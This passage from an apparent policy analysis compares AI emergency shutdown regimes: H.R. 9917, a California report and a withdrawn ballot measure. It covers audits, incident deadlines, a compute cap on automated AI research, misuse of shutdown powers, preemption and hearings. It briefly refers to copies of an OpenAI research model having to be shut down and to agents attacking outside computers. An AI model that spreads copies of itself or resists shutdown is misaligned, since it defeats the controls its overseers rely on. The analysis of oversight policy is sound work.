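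The state would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR, the group that investigated OpenAI's agents, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they keep getting work. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. An auditor that did not need the developer's approval could more easily report that a shutdown procedure had failed.

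Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days now. Under the shorter deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by about July 22, when it was still shutting down copies of its research model. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they could shut a model down in an emergency, and a state inspector could watch the demonstration.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected the report's kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but concluded that it was useful on emergency powers. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive comments, quotes his view. The governor's office chose the comments, so they do not represent wider opinion of the report. Bullock also noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers.

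### The cap on automated research

The report's most unusual proposal would give the state a standby power to cap the computing that companies use for automated AI research, in which AI is used to build better AI. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use for this. The cap would not apply at first, so officials would have time to collect figures before deciding whether it was necessary.

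Such a cap could slow the development of new models even if the developer never released anything. The waiting period in Amodei's plan instead temporarily restricts the use of one new model. Under a cap, a company could still use its newest model, but on fewer chips.

The limit would be hard to keep effective. Suppose the state allowed a developer 10,000 chips for automated research. If better software let each chip run twice as many agents, the developer could double its research without adding chips. The state would have to keep lowering the cap or find a way to measure the research itself. It would also need to define research. An agent that repairs billing software clearly isn't doing research, but one that speeds up the company's data centres is harder to classify because its work helps both customers and the next training run.

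AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, wants verifiers to make it their first priority to monitor progress towards AI that designs its own successors. It also supports applying the rules to any company with large research spending, whatever its revenue. Unlike H.R. 9917, this would cover a laboratory that builds powerful models for its own use and sells nothing.

None of these proposals is law yet. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority" starting in January.

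### The ballot measure

A Californian named Alexander Oldham had proposed a more formal system a year earlier. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would have created a seven-member commission to review how frontier developers protected the public from job losses, physical harm, loss of human control, election manipulation and concentrated power. Companies that matched the industry's best practices would have received a certificate valid for one year.

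The commission could have revoked a company's certificate after giving written notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Revocation would have slowed the company's next major increase in its models' capabilities or reach, but it would not have shut down its current service. A certified company would have had to give 14 days' notice before such an increase, while an uncertified one would have had to give 45 days' notice and risk a delay of up to 180 days.

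The commission could have delayed a company only if a certified competitor had already shown that better protection was feasible, and it could never have delayed the whole industry. This rule would have pushed careless companies to catch up with careful ones. But if every developer had failed to solve a danger, the commission could have acted only through a separate emergency power. Emergency orders would have taken effect immediately and lapsed after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and extended them for up to 60 days.

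The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* that the system would cost tens of millions of dollars a year and that the companies would pay most of it. Oldham needed 546,651 signatures and could begin collecting them on 5 February, according to the California Secretary of State. He withdrew the measure three weeks later, before voters could decide on it. Hackeling (2026) notified county officials in *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*.

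### What each design could stop

| Activity | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report | Withdrawn ballot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No express power, though stopping inference would interrupt reinforcement learning | Outside checks during training, controls on computing power, and a possible cap on automated research | Notice before a much larger run, and a possible delay |
| Service to the public | Anything from suspended accounts to full shutdown, after an incident | Immediate shutdown in an emergency | Delays to major expansions, and emergency orders |
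| Internal use | Uncertain for models the company does not sell | Controls on agents and employees' access | Emergency orders covering work in California |
| Released weights | Only copies that a large company hosts | Little effect once copies have spread | Assessment before release, but no control afterwards |

California's report reaches furthest into a company's internal operations. The ballot measure was the most explicit about model weights. It treated publishing them as an increase in capability that needed an assessment first, and it stopped covering a model once anyone could freely use, modify and share it. This matches what a government can realistically control. However, the measure limited most of the commission's power over training to work done in California on machines located there, so a developer could have moved a disputed training run to a data centre in Texas.

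### Political misuse and mistakes

A president who disliked a developer could use a shutdown power to punish it, and H.R. 9917 offers only modest protection against this. The Homeland Security Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, would have to consult two other presidential appointees but would not need their agreement. DHS would have to report each order to Congress, but with no deadline. Freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the non-public information companies submitted, so outsiders might see little of the evidence. The loose definition of loss of control makes abuse easier, because an official looking for a pretext could probably find some unintended behaviour in any widely used model.

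Supporters can answer that the government already has a cruder power in export controls. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had no interagency review and gave no clear conditions for ending the halt, while H.R. 9917 at least lists its triggers and names a court. That would be an improvement if the bill replaced export controls, but it leaves them as they are, so an administration could choose whichever power had fewer conditions. The ballot measure would have divided appointments to the commission among the governor, the attorney general and the legislature, making it harder for one politician to control the decision.

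Honest mistakes may be more common than abuse. Suppose 5 of every 100 alarming reports describe a real emergency, and officials order a shutdown in 90 percent of real emergencies and 10 percent of false alarms. They would issue about 14 orders, and nine or ten would be mistaken. Better evidence would reduce these mistakes, which is why Bureau of AI recommends that lawmakers specify what would trigger an order. Starting with a milder step would also limit the harm from each mistake.

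Businesses that depend on a model would bear much of the disruption from a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern soon after Lieu introduced his bill. The bill calls for warning users and, where possible, moving them to a backup or an earlier version. That could work for a company that summarises documents, but it would be less reassuring to a hospital that had tested its software with only one model. Critical services therefore need to test their backups before an emergency.

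Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that brakes let cars go fast, and that developers who can control their agents will win more customers. His argument is persuasive for the duty to build a kill switch, since a bank would want its supplier to be able to stop a faulty agent, but less so for the government's power to use one, which gives the bank a new reason to worry about losing its service.

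### Federal law and free speech

Congress could prevent California from using its own shutdown power. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state that kept its shutdown power under such a law would still lose much of the information it needs to decide when to use it. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

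Lieu accepts that federal law could override state rules if it set a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A state order could face legal challenges even if Congress did nothing. Developers would probably argue that California has no authority to shut down a service in Florida. The ballot measure tried to avoid this by limiting the commission to work done in California and service to Californian users. But switching a model off only for Californians would do little to stop an agent attacking computers elsewhere. The state has a stronger claim over what employees do in San Francisco offices, where OpenAI and Anthropic do much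 of their work.

There is also a free-speech objection, because a shutdown cuts off millions of lawful answers along with the dangerous ones. An order is easier to defend when it responds to something an agent did, such as breaking into a server, than to what a chatbot told people, and most of the triggers in H.R. 9917 concern conduct. Oldham's measure stated that it regulated AI systems as commercial products, and it required courts to apply their strictest test to any order based on the content of protected expression. A judge would not have to accept that description, but the measure would have encouraged officials to explain their orders in terms of what a system could do.

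### Acting first or hearing first

A hearing before a shutdown would catch some mistakes, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage before the hearing takes place. H.R. 9917, California's report and the ballot measure would all let the government act before a hearing in an emergency. American law allows this in other dangerous industries. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal mining law that let inspectors stop hazardous work before any hearing, partly because mine owners could get a quick review afterwards.

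The mining law required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. An order generally expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing. H.R. 9917 has the same five-day period, but it lets DHS deny a request by not answering it, and its orders never expire. A developer could wait months for the appeals court to decide.

The ballot measure was better on this point. A company could have had a first court hearing within 72 hours, and the commission would have had to hold its own hearing within 14 days to keep an order in force. If the 14-day rule had applied to the June order, which lasted 18 days, the government would have had to defend its evidence at a hearing or let Fable 5 reopen four days earlier.

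Whether officials need to act before a hearing also depends on the activity. Closing a hosted service is easy to reverse, so a halt of a few days is a reasonable precaution when the evidence is serious but incomplete. Publishing weights cannot be reversed, which justifies a short hold before the upload even if the hearing comes later. An order to delete weights should wait for a judge, because preserving them under supervision protects the public almost as well. Officials could also hold a hearing before capping automated research, since they would normally see the need for a cap weeks in advance. An order to stop a training run can usually wait for a hearing too, unless the model is already acting on computers outside the developer's control.
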